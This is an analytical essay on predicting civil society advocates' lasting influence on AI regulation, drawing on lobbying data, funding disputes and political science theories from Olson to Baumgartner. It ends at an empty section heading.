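# Predicting the Long-Run Influence of Civil Society Advocates on AI Regulation

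## What advocates do and what counts as lasting influence

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and court decisions that limit how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Both companies and civil society advocates try to shape it. Civil society advocates are groups and people outside government who campaign for a public rule without mainly seeking commercial gain. Some people say that those who follow the AI industry professionally (company policy staff, analysts, trade reporters and investors) underestimate advocates' influence. That may be true, but testing it requires defining who counts as an advocate and what it means for an advocate to have had a lasting effect on a rule.

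### The groups and their opponents

Consumer groups treat AI as a product that can hurt or cheat the person using it. They include Public Citizen, a US group that also tracks corporate lobbying, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology. Digital rights groups, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), came to AI through their work on privacy and surveillance. Algorithmic accountability researchers and campaigners study what happens when software helps decide who is hired, given a loan or visited by the police, and they ask for audits and a right to contest the result. The AI Now Institute does policy research in this area, and in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, invited the institute's leaders to advise on AI. AI safety groups are mostly newer and worry about catastrophe,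 such as a very capable model that helps someone build a weapon or that people can no longer control.

These groups overlap but also disagree. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers on the "AI ethics" side, who thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harm the industry was already doing. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) found a similar split over the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Older digital rights groups argued from fundamental rights, while newer US-based groups argued from existential and systemic risk. Fenner thinks one idea of risk is likely to win out over the other because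 civil society has so little room in EU policy-making. It is therefore incomplete to say that advocates won without saying which ones.

Civil society advocates face opposing lobbying from companies and from trade associations, which firms in an industry pay to represent them jointly. In *Generative Influence*, written for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) used US federal lobbying disclosures to identify 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairings. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists working on AI.

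Public Citizen is a party to this fight, and the count is a rough one. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in the year weighs as much as one who did nothing else. The remaining 18% includes universities and unions, which means the advocates' own share is smaller still. Nor does every corporate lobbyist oppose regulation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, and notes that some companies favor more oversight. (Meta by itself spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.)

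### Who pays the advocates

The AI Now Institute accepts no money from corporate donors. Other groups do, which makes the distinction between advocate and industry less clear.

Public First Action is a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has several political committees attached to it. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, says it has given the group a total of $40 million for public education and policy work, none of it for influencing the election of any candidate. That restriction covers Anthropic's own money, but the gift presumably leaves the group freer to spend other donors' money on elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a field guide to US AI politics, adds that Anthropic's chief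 executive and some of its researchers gave directly to the political committees.

Anthropic's funding of Public First Action could count as industry money or safety money. Gage files the whole network under "AI Safety", but Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names Anthropic among the "Big AI" donors whose giving it criticizes. Anthropic can point out that it asks for rules that would bind Anthropic itself, including a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. A cynic can reply that rules a rich and careful laboratory already meets mostly burden its rivals. It would help to see how Public First Action behaves when a rule it likes would hurt Anthropic, but the public record so far contains little evidence of this.

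In a messier case from California, Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped their rival ballot measures on children and chatbots in January 2026 and backed a single one. Months earlier, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint text itself, and that the measure would require age checks, give parents controls and ban advertising aimed at children. EPIC (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it protected the company, partly by limiting families' ability to sue.

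Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that people working with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition were blindsided to learn that OpenAI was funding it. The funding was in a sense public, since OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a Form 409 the company filed with the state in January, lists the committee with "sponsored by OpenAI" in its name. But child-safety organizers don't usually read such filings.

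OpenAI, in turn, has alleged that groups opposing it may depend on people who own stakes in its competitors, and it has tried to find out who funds them. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected a link between one group and Elon Musk because the group's chair lived in a house that belonged to a company called Tesla Place, LLC. But the owners explained that the name came from their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

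In *The Flood*, Leicht describes AI safety advocacy in Washington as a handful of organizations and expects a wave of new money from staff at AI laboratories. The sensible approach is to classify groups by their main purpose while also noting who funds them. Company funding alone does not make a group a lobbyist for the company, so Common Sense Media and Public First Action count as advocates. A committee that a company sponsors to promote its own measure counts as part of the company's side, whatever its name. When a single clause sets a group's stated purpose against the company's interest, the group's choice on that clause is evidence of which it puts first. EPIC read the limit on lawsuits as such a clause, and Common Sense Media sided with the company on it.

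### Routes to a rule

Political scientists use the term "venue" for a place where policy can change. Advocates have roughly five routes through these venues, and a campaign that fails on one often tries another.

In the US Congress and nearly every state, a committee examines a bill, or proposed law, and two chambers must pass the same text before the president or governor signs or vetoes it. Most bills die in committee without a vote. Advocates look for a legislator to sponsor the bill, then supply wording and witnesses. The children's chatbot bill that OpenAI fought passed the California legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of a new one, Senate Bill 1119.

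Legislatures often write a general duty and leave an agency such as the FTC to set out in rules what the duty requires. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final version, which a court can still strike down. The work is slow and technical, so it suits organizations with paid staff.

Advocates can sue under existing law or help an injured person sue. A ruling binds the company in the case and may guide later cases. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they link to ChatGPT, according to EPIC. Companies also sue to get rules thrown out.

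About half of US states let citizens who collect enough signatures put a proposed law directly to the voters as a ballot measure. This is expensive, and sponsors often use a measure as a threat, offering to drop it if the legislature passes something they can accept. The joint California measure did not reach the campaign stage in the spring. Its backers put it on hold after a February meeting with opposing groups and turned to the legislature instead, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

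Elections change who writes the laws. Much of the money spent to influence them goes through super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Ahead of the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

How much one route to influence can make up for another depends on the country. Weiler, Eichenberger and colleagues (2018) point out in *More equal than others* that many parliaments only amend what the administration has drafted, so a group that was absent from the drafting gets involved late. Where the branches of government actually check each other, a group that loses in one branch has more chance to influence the next.

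### Access, success and influence

A meeting with a senator is a form of access, which Weiler and colleagues define as getting past a threshold that a gatekeeper controls, such as by gaining a seat on an advisory committee. They argue that most groups need access to have influence, but that access alone is not enough. Their study of Switzerland also shows why a list of invitations can overstate advocates' access. Swiss policy-makers were as willing to admit citizen groups as business associations and unions, but they then gave the business associations and unions more access.

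An advocacy group succeeds when policy ends up matching what it wanted, whether or not the group caused it. Its influence is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a consumer group asks a state to make chatbots disclose that they are machines. The legislature passes the law, and the group claims victory. But the speaker had already promised the bill after a newspaper story, and the largest chatbot company, which had added the notice to its own product a year earlier, wanted its rivals to do the same. If the bill had a 90% chance of passing without the group and a 93% chance with it, the group succeeded completely, but its influence on passage was three percentage points.

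The group's influence would be much larger if, two weeks before the vote, lobbyists for a smaller company had circulated an amendment letting firms bury the notice in their terms of service, and the group had talked three legislators out of it. The law and the group's press release would be the same. If the group had instead asked for heavy fines, got none, and spent the whole session holding off a repeal of the existing rules, its work would count as a defeat on a scorecard, even though the outcome would have been worse without the group.

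Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, calls this last situation counteractive lobbying and gives it as one of three reasons why influence is hard to measure. The others are that groups work through many channels and that they act at different stages, from setting the agenda to carrying out the decision. He expects that studies comparing outcomes with what groups wanted will overstate influence, since public opinion or a stronger ally may have produced the outcome. Researchers who trace a decision step by step tend to understate it, because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence and they take those gaps to mean that there was no influence.

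The same caution applies to business. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge of mostly corporate lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. They document many lobbyists and very little regulation, which shows that corporations got the outcome they wanted, but they did not test whether Congress would have acted with half as many lobbyists. Firms can also get their way without visible effort, which a count of lobbying meetings would miss. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own perceptions, but they fit the idea that officials look after some economically important interests unprompted.

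### Four tests of lasting influence

Advocates' influence lasts if it affects a rule that is adopted, enforced, and still in force after a change of government or a serious attempt to weaken it. The rule's wording needs a separate test, because a rule can meet these three conditions and still require almost nothing.

- Adoption: a legislature, agency, court or electorate has made the rule binding. A hearing does not count, and neither does a voluntary pledge or a bill that passes one chamber.
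- Strength of the text: the final wording contains a good part of what the advocate asked for, and it requires something companies were not already doing. Definitions, exemptions, penalties and the question of who may sue usually decide this.
- Enforcement: an authority or a court has used the rule, or companies have visibly changed a product to comply with it. Quiet compliance counts, so an absence of fines is not automatically a failure.
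- Survival of a later attack: the rule has come through a repeal bill, a lawsuit, a hostile new government or something of similar weight, with its main duties intact.

The main threat to state AI rules in the US is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to get a preemption provision through Congress in 2025, and that December President Trump issued an executive order that attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Advocates who help defeat such an attempt get credit under survival, even though no new rule results.

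Many AI laws are too new to have faced any challenge. They should be recorded as "not yet known", even though most of the data will then fall in that category, because counting them as survivors would mistake newness for durability. A law can pass all four tests even if advocates contributed nothing to it, so measuring their influence also requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without them.

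### What "underestimate" would have to mean

Testing whether observers underestimate advocates requires predictions recorded before the outcome. Researchers can then count both the campaigns that won when observers expected them to lose and the campaigns that lost when observers expected them to win. Anecdotes are a poor substitute because people retell the story of a parents' group that beat an industry but tend to forget a bill that everyone expected to pass and that died in committee.

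Even an honest count can mislead, because most campaigns fail. Suppose ten of 100 campaigns succeed, and nobody could have picked out the ten in advance. "This one will fail" is then the best single guess for each campaign, but an observer who always makes it is wrong ten times, always in the same direction, and looks biased against advocates. Probabilities remove this problem. An observer who gave every campaign a 10% chance was right on average, one who said 2% underestimated advocates, and one who said 30% overestimated them. Trade reporters seldom give percentages, so much of the evidence will consist of phrases like "faces long odds", whose meaning is open to argument.

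A prediction also has to be judged against the outcome it forecasts. An analyst who writes that a law "will change nothing" is making a forecast about enforcement, which may take years to check, so the law's passage doesn't prove the analyst wrong.

General statements about who has power are weaker evidence than dated forecasts, and they are mixed. Dür warns that when researchers ask expert observers to rate influence, the experts may just repeat accepted beliefs such as "big companies are powerful", which is roughly how people would think if the underestimation claim were true. But he also reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organizations complain that business gets its way, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organizations. Those lobbyists do not seem to underestimate their opponents, at least in what they tell researchers.

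## Theories of when public-interest groups beat industry

The economist Mancur Olson gave a theoretical reason to expect that business usually wins. He argued in 1965 that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, and that large groups are especially bad at acting together. Later theorists have tried to explain why consumer, environmental and safety groups sometimes win anyway.

### Olson's collective action problem

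A rule that makes a product safer benefits everyone who uses the product, including people who did nothing to get the rule. Each user would therefore like someone else to pay for the campaign. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let V_g be what the rule is worth to the whole group, V_i what it is worth to one member, and C the cost of getting it. The member's fraction of the benefit, F_i, is V_i divided by V_g. Olson expects the group to get its rule if at least one member satisfies

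F_i > C / V_g

Multiplying both sides by V_g gives V_i > C. In other words, one member has to gain more than the whole campaign costs.

Suppose a ban on a misleading subscription charge would save ten million chatbot users $5 each, and a campaign for the ban costs $1 million. The ban is worth $50 million to the users, but each user gets only one ten-millionth of that, and the inequality requires more than one-fiftieth. Even a $20 donation would lose the donor money. If it raised the chance of success in proportion to its size, by 1 in 50,000, the donor's expected return would be a hundredth of a cent. Now suppose the ban would cost five companies $10 million each. Any one of them would be willing to spend $1 million to defeat it.

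Companies free-ride too, because each stops spending on lobbying when its own share of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost, regardless of what its rivals would gain. Olson therefore expects even small groups to lobby less than would be best for them collectively, though still much more than large groups do.

Large groups that do organize usually have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. US farm organizations had links to insurance companies and cooperatives, doctors' associations offered publications and referrals, and unions made membership a condition of the job. Lobbying was a by-product of organizations that people had other reasons to join. Consumers mostly lack these incentives. Olson later wrote in an economics dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), that there is no major country where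 most consumers belong to an organization that works mainly for them.

According to the political scientist Melnick, Olson's logic implies that if interest groups matter much in lawmaking, citizens' interest in clean air should be systematically underrepresented. Yet DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) described explosive growth over the previous fifteen years in US regulation of the environment, health, safety and consumer protection, the fields where Olson's logic would lead one to expect the least.

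Olson called his theory of collective action "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which speak up for people other than their supporters, and many AI advocates do so at least in part. A rich donor may also have enough reason to fund a campaign alone. Someone who values a safety law at $50 million will pay $1 million for the campaign whether or not anyone else contributes. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson added that if a benefit is infinite, such as heaven on earth, even a minuscule rise in its probability could justify a contribution. A donor who thinks AI threatens human survival can reason the same way.

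Olson was wary of counting every good feeling a donor gets as a benefit, because then no evidence could refute the theory. A narrower part of his prediction survives: AI users won't form a mass lobby just because they share an interest, so advocates will depend on a few committed people and large funders. This fits the groups active in AI policy fairly well, so losing one funder could hurt them badly.

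### Wilson's policy entrepreneurs

The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked whom a proposed policy would burden and whom it would benefit. Either group could be a few people or nearly everyone, which gives four combinations. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
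| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian | Higher welfare payments |
| A few | A few | Interest group | Telecommunications |
| Nearly everyone | A few | Client | Rivers and harbors |
| A few | Nearly everyone | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes |

Most of the rules AI advocates want are in the last row, where, by Olson's logic, advocates are least likely to win. Wilson thought such rules could pass if a policy entrepreneur, such as a campaigner, senator or journalist, did the work that the beneficiaries would not do for themselves. The entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to stir up a view people already half hold, puts opponents on the defensive, and ties the bill to a value few politicians want to oppose, such as clean air.

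In an appendix he added in 1971, Olson also described entrepreneurs who organize large groups by inventing selective incentives. Wilson's entrepreneur doesn't need members, because politicians who want votes may act for people who belong to no organization. Olson accepted that politicians may do this when the economist Richard Wagner raised the point, but he insisted that being organized still makes a good deal of difference.

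*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) describes Wilson's scheme as a classification of policy changes, so AI regulation as a whole has no single place in the table. A tax break for data centers is client politics, a copyright dispute between AI companies and publishers is interest group politics, and a bill making companies liable for harm to children is probably entrepreneurial politics.

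DeLong relays a harder objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. This is common with AI bills. A sponsor will argue that a few giant laboratories will bear the costs, while opponents will argue that startups and ordinary users will. If legislators believe the opponents, the bill becomes a majoritarian question and the sponsor loses the advantage of a small, unpopular target. So the table is more useful for seeing what the two sides will argue about than for predicting a vote.

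Wilson argued in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975) that the separation of powers makes new programs hard to start without a crisis, an extraordinary majority, very little publicity or an argument from the public interest. Once a program exists, he argued, the relationships that grow up around it make it exceptionally hard for a later majority to change. This inertia helps advocates who win a rule, but it will also protect a federal law preempting state AI rules if industry wins one.

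### Culpepper's quiet politics

Wilson's account doesn't explain why an entrepreneur succeeds in one year and fails in another. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, emphasizes salience, the amount of public and media attention an issue gets. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate control, including takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, business elites generally got the rules they preferred.

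When few voters are watching, legislators have little to lose by deferring to experts, many of whom work in the industry. Governments also hand questions to expert committees that may include companies' own managers. Culpepper thinks this deference, together with greater lobbying capacity, gives managers more influence than campaign donations do. Much of AI regulation fits this pattern. For example, few voters will follow an argument about how to count the computing power used to train a model.

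Public attention makes it riskier for politicians to defer to business. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) recounts that united business interests in Switzerland lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration. Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and, according to *American Affairs*, found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

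Public attention can also divide an industry. Culpepper writes that once it was clear the British government would impose structural reform on large banks after the financial crisis, each bank began to look after its own problems. AI companies already disagree about regulation, so a determined government might find it easy to play them off against each other.

But business can also win fights that attract a lot of public attention. Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax by describing it as a killer of small and medium-sized companies, a description that newspapers repeated. Low public attention can also help groups other than companies, and Culpepper cites research on Denmark, where powerful unions do well in negotiations that the public barely notices.

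Public attention doesn't last. In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals turn vague public opinion into outrage and give policy entrepreneurs an opening. Prospect's review of the book notes that the embarrassment may restrain industry's allies in the legislature only temporarily. The interviewer in Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* says scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the US.

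Advocates' influence is particularly hard to sustain once public attention fades. A legislature may pass an AI law at the height of a scandal and leave an agency to write the definitions two years later, when reporters have moved on but the companies' lawyers are still involved. Culpepper's theory suggests that industry will then recover some of what it lost. Wilson's account of entrenched programs gives more reason to expect the law to last. Both could be right about the same law if its title and main duty survive while its exemptions grow.

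### Trumbull's case for weak interests

*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull 2012) rejects the premise that diffuse interests, meaning small stakes spread over many people, are too hard to organize and too weak to shape policy. Culpepper's endorsement, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day*, describes the book as making the "bold and startling" claim that diffuse interests dominate policy-making in the advanced democracies.

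Trumbull thinks the main obstacle to influencing policy is legitimacy. A legislator has to be able to defend a decision in public, and a company's wish for higher profits is a weak justification. Activists can supply a better one, such as protecting people from harm or giving them access to something they need. They succeed by forming what Trumbull calls legitimacy coalitions with regulators and sometimes with part of the industry. He uses this to explain why industry had less power over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States than people commonly think.

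A defender of Olson could answer that such coalitions owe much of their success to a concentrated interest within them. DeLong cites a book in which Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how the US Clean Air Act became a multibillion-dollar bail-out for producers of high-sulfur coal. The law pushed power plants toward cleaning their smoke, even where burning cleaner coal would have been cheaper. The apparent victory of the public over industry was also a victory of one part of the coal industry over another. Farm policy is also an awkward example for Trumbull, because Olson used farm organizations to show how a large group can organize.

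Trumbull's side can reply that nearly every rule helps some company, so this defense could explain away almost any victory. It also doesn't explain why the coal producers needed environmentalists, since they could have asked for the bail-out directly if money and organization had been enough. A cause that officials already regard as legitimate may also need very little organization, perhaps only a dozen staff with a good argument and a friend in the agency.

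Olson and Trumbull disagree partly because they address different questions. Olson's theory is mainly about who will organize, and he looks right about that in AI, where corporations and their trade groups account for most of the lobbying. Trumbull's claim is about who wins. The cases he chose show that diffuse interests can win, but finding out how often they do would require a sample of issues picked without regard to the result.

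Trumbull and Culpepper conflict more directly over low-salience issues. Culpepper expects business to win them, while Trumbull's coalitions could prevail through sympathetic regulators even if the public never notices. Advocates had such an opportunity when the FTC brought in the AI Now Institute's leaders in 2021. But a new president can appoint different regulators, so rules that depend on one friendly official are unlikely to have lasting influence.

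### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that US policy on most issues barely changes for years and then changes a lot at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

Baumgartner and Jones attribute the stable periods to a policy monopoly, in which a small set of officials and interests controls the venue where decisions are made, and a favorable public image of the policy keeps other politicians away. Challengers fail because nobody with authority wants to hear them. If the image worsens, though, a rival committee, a court or a state government may claim a role. Its hearings produce more bad publicity, which attracts still more officials.

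Civilian nuclear power is their best-known case. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress ran policy, and most people associated the technology with progress. Critics later raised their objections in licensing hearings, courts and state governments, where safety got more attention. Congress broke up the commission in the mid-1970s and then abolished the committee. New reactor orders had all but stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so dating the collapse from the accident leaves out most of the campaign.

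The two sides behave as this theory would suggest. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) examined 98 Washington issues and found that defenders of existing policy try to contain a conflict, while challengers try to widen it and recruit government allies. It may therefore be sensible for an advocate who keeps losing in Congress to file a lawsuit or talk to a state legislator, since one new venue might be enough to start the feedback.

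Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, which he set out in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, covers a longer period, and he recommended studying policy over a decade or more. His coalitions contain legislators, agency staff, researchers and journalists as well as pressure groups. Shared beliefs hold each coalition together, and Sabatier arranged them in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature and values. Policy core beliefs concern the basic approach to one field, for example whether AI companies should have to prove a model safe before release. Secondary beliefs cover details such as reporting deadlines.

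Coalitions learn from evidence and often change their minds about details, but they rarely give up their core policy beliefs. Sabatier therefore expected major policy change to require a shock from outside the field, such as an election, a recession or a disaster. A coalition also has to be ready to use the shock. Its years of writing reports, drafting bills and befriending staff may look useless until the shock comes.

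Baumgartner and Jones would put more weight on feedback between attention and venues, which can turn a modest event into a large change. Sabatier would ask who had spent the previous ten years preparing. The explanations are compatible, but they imply different forecasts for a new group with a lot of publicity and few connections. Baumgartner and Jones would give it a fair chance if it finds a receptive venue. Sabatier would give it a lower chance, though the group might join an older coalition, as digital rights campaigners did when they brought their privacy work to AI.

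The framework has two problems when applied to AI. Scholars developed it largely on US environmental and energy policy, where the sides had argued for years. In AI, the coalitions are still forming, and the technology can change greatly between a bill's introduction and the vote. A ten-year horizon also makes the theory hard to disprove, because if a campaign has achieved nothing after six years, a supporter can say that the shock hasn't come yet.

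### How an observer could go wrong

Suppose policy on some issue has a 5% chance of changing sharply in any year. An observer who predicts every year that it won't will be right in about 19 years out of 20 and will probably get a reputation for good judgment. In the remaining year the observer will be badly wrong, and a company that relied on the forecast will have no plan for the new law.

One surprise doesn't show that a yearly estimate of 5% was too low. It would be a mistake to lower the estimate to zero after several quiet years, or to keep it at 5% when a scandal is front-page news and a senator has taken up the cause. A company planning a decade ahead could still underestimate the risk even with a correct yearly estimate, because small chances add up over repeated attempts.

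Each theory suggests a different reason an estimate of advocates' influence could be wrong. An observer who relies on Olson may count members and lobbyists and miss a policy entrepreneur who needs neither. Culpepper expects industry to do well in technical rule-making, but someone whose experience comes from that setting may assume the same companies will do equally well in a televised fight about children. Trumbull would look for a friendly regulator, and Baumgartner and Jones would look for a court or state that has just taken an interest in the issue. Observers who watch only Congress could miss both.

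Expert consensus on these theories can be wrong. *Politics of Unregulation* quotes the economists Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan, who wrote that the economic theory of regulation had "long ago put public interest theories of politics to rest". A forecaster who took that claim literally would have struggled to explain the environmental and consumer laws of the preceding decades.

It is just as easy to overestimate advocates' influence. An observer who extrapolates from a year of heavy public attention will expect many strict rules, but the result may be a few hearings and a weak bill. Sabatier's framework suggests that early judgments can mislead in either direction, because two years into a campaign, a group that is building a coalition can look identical to one that is getting nowhere.

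Beliefs about which side will win can also affect the outcome. DeLong argues that the spread of capture theory, the view that regulated industries end up controlling their regulators, strongly influenced the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s. Advocates who expect companies to capture an AI agency have a reason to demand that injured people have the right to sue, since that right would remain if the agency stopped enforcing the law.

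## Statistical studies of who gets the policy they want

Measuring how often advocates beat industry requires a list of issues chosen before anyone knows the results. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) uses such a list, compiled between 1999 and 2002. It follows 98 randomly chosen US federal issues for about four years each and records who got what they wanted.

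### A random sample of lobbying issues

Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists work on, so the team randomly selected organizations from the disclosure reports they file when they lobby Congress, giving those that filed more reports a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers who see patients in nursing facilities. Derewicz notes in *In the lobbies of congress, money matters* that bills on 47 of the issues never reached the floor of the House or Senate for a vote, so a study of recorded votes would have missed nearly half the sample.

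The team treated everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides and 2,221 major participants, about 40% of whom were government officials. Typically one side wanted a particular change and another wanted to keep existing policy.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues that did change, 27 changed substantially and 13 modestly. A campaign for a new AI rule challenges the status quo, so a forecaster should start by giving it at most a four-in-ten chance of success over four years. The odds are lower still if rival challengers want different changes, as they did on 22 of the issues. Advocates who oppose federal preemption of state AI laws are defending the status quo, so the odds favor them.

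### How little money predicted

Citizen groups, the study's term for organizations that represent a cause rather than a business or profession, were much poorer than their opponents. They reported spending an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with just over $1 million for corporations.

Yet money was barely related to success. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between a single organization's resources and its success was below 0.10 for campaign contributions, lobbying spending, assets, membership and the hiring of former officials. For each side's combined resources, the correlation was 0.08.

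The synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change* gives this finding as a percentage, with differences in resources accounting for under 5% of why some efforts succeeded and others failed. Such percentages make an effect sound smaller than it is. A factor that explains 4% of the variation has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. If half of all sides won, the better-resourced half would then win 60% of the time and the other half 40%. The team's correlation of 0.08 is small even by this measure, at about 54% against 46%.

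For each issue, the team also checked whether the side with more of a given resource won. Their results changed between a July 2008 manuscript and the revised table in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008), a set of class slides from that November.

| Resource | Side with more of it won (manuscript) | Side with more of it won (revised) | Issues compared (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
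| High-level government allies | 45% | 78% | 23 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 63% | 35 |
| Mid-level government allies | 56% | 60% | 48 |
| Business finances | 48% | 53% | 34 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 52% | 58 |
| Association finances | 55% | 50% | 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 50% | 58 |
| Membership | 53% | 50% | 58 |

On the measures of money, the richer side won between 50% and 53% of the time. The manuscript's figures of 45% and 56% are both for government allies, so they should not be read as the range for the richer side. The revised figures leave out ties and issues with no opposing side, but that can't fully explain the rise from 45% to 78% for high-level government allies. 45% of the original 31 issues is 14 wins and 78% of the remaining 23 is 18, and dropping issues cannot add wins. The team presumably corrected some of its coding as well. *Partners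 in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2014) cites the published book for 78% on high-level allies and 50% on campaign contributions, which matches the revised table.

The study rules out the idea that the richer side nearly always wins, but it could have missed a moderate advantage. The manuscript argues that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. A sample of 58 issues would almost certainly detect a true rate of 80%, but if the true rate were 60%, a standard calculation gives only about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result. The study's 52% figure for lobbying spending is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 64%.

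### Why money may matter anyway

Rich and poor organizations are often on the same side. Phone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills, and consumer and Mexican-American groups let the campaign use their names. Everyone on a side wins or loses together, so when a phone company and a small charity are on the same side, their individual wealth can't be used to distinguish winners from losers.

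Opponents also respond to each other. The two sides' resources had a correlation of 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 on issues where it changed. If two coalitions each spend $5 million and cancel each other out, the outcome looks the same as if spending had no effect, even though either coalition might have lost badly had it spent nothing.

Any effect of money should therefore be easiest to see on issues where one side had far more money, but the team found only 19 of them. Challengers had a large advantage on 12, and policy changed on five of those (42%). That is almost exactly the rate for the whole sample, though the team's manuscript lists these cases as evidence that the wealthy side tends to win. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage on the other seven issues and kept that policy in place on six. The richer side won 11 of the 19, and much of that margin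 could come from the usual advantage of defending the status quo.

To separate these effects, the team built statistical models that measured each side's resources relative to its opponents' and held several other factors constant. The table gives the estimated probability that a side had succeeded after two years. For challengers, success includes modest change.

| Situation | Status quo side | Challengers |
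|---|---|---|
| Relative resources at the 20th percentile | .76 | .17 |
| Relative resources at the 80th percentile | .94 | .32 |
| President's administration on the other side | .29 | .06 |
| Administration not on the other side | .88 | .24 |

A well-resourced challenger was nearly twice as likely to succeed as a poorly resourced one, but would still usually fail. The .32 probability may also be a little high. The coefficient behind it fell from 0.72 in the manuscript to 0.54 in the slides, which is no longer significant by the usual two-sided test, but Baumgartner left the probabilities unchanged. If nothing else in the model changed, the later coefficient implies a probability of about .28.

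After four years, the estimated advantage of resources was about half as large for defenders and fell short of the usual standard of significance. For challengers, it was indistinguishable from zero. One of Baumgartner's slides is titled "These models don't work very well", which is true for challengers, since knowing every variable in the model would have helped very little in predicting which of them would succeed within four years.

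Lobbying can also be worth the money when its effect is tiny. LSE's *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* describes economist Karam Kang's estimates for US energy policy. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points. That is poor value for most advocates, but a company would break even if the policy were worth $250 million to it, and some policies are worth far more.

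How a group spends its money probably matters too. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy, but it can buy things* (2013) reports a survey of lobbyists in which assigning more people to an issue did not improve success, but lobbying in more venues did, which wealthier employers were more likely to do. Lack of money therefore hurts a small advocacy group that can afford to lobby only in Congress, even if another lobbyist there would make no difference.

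### Allies in government

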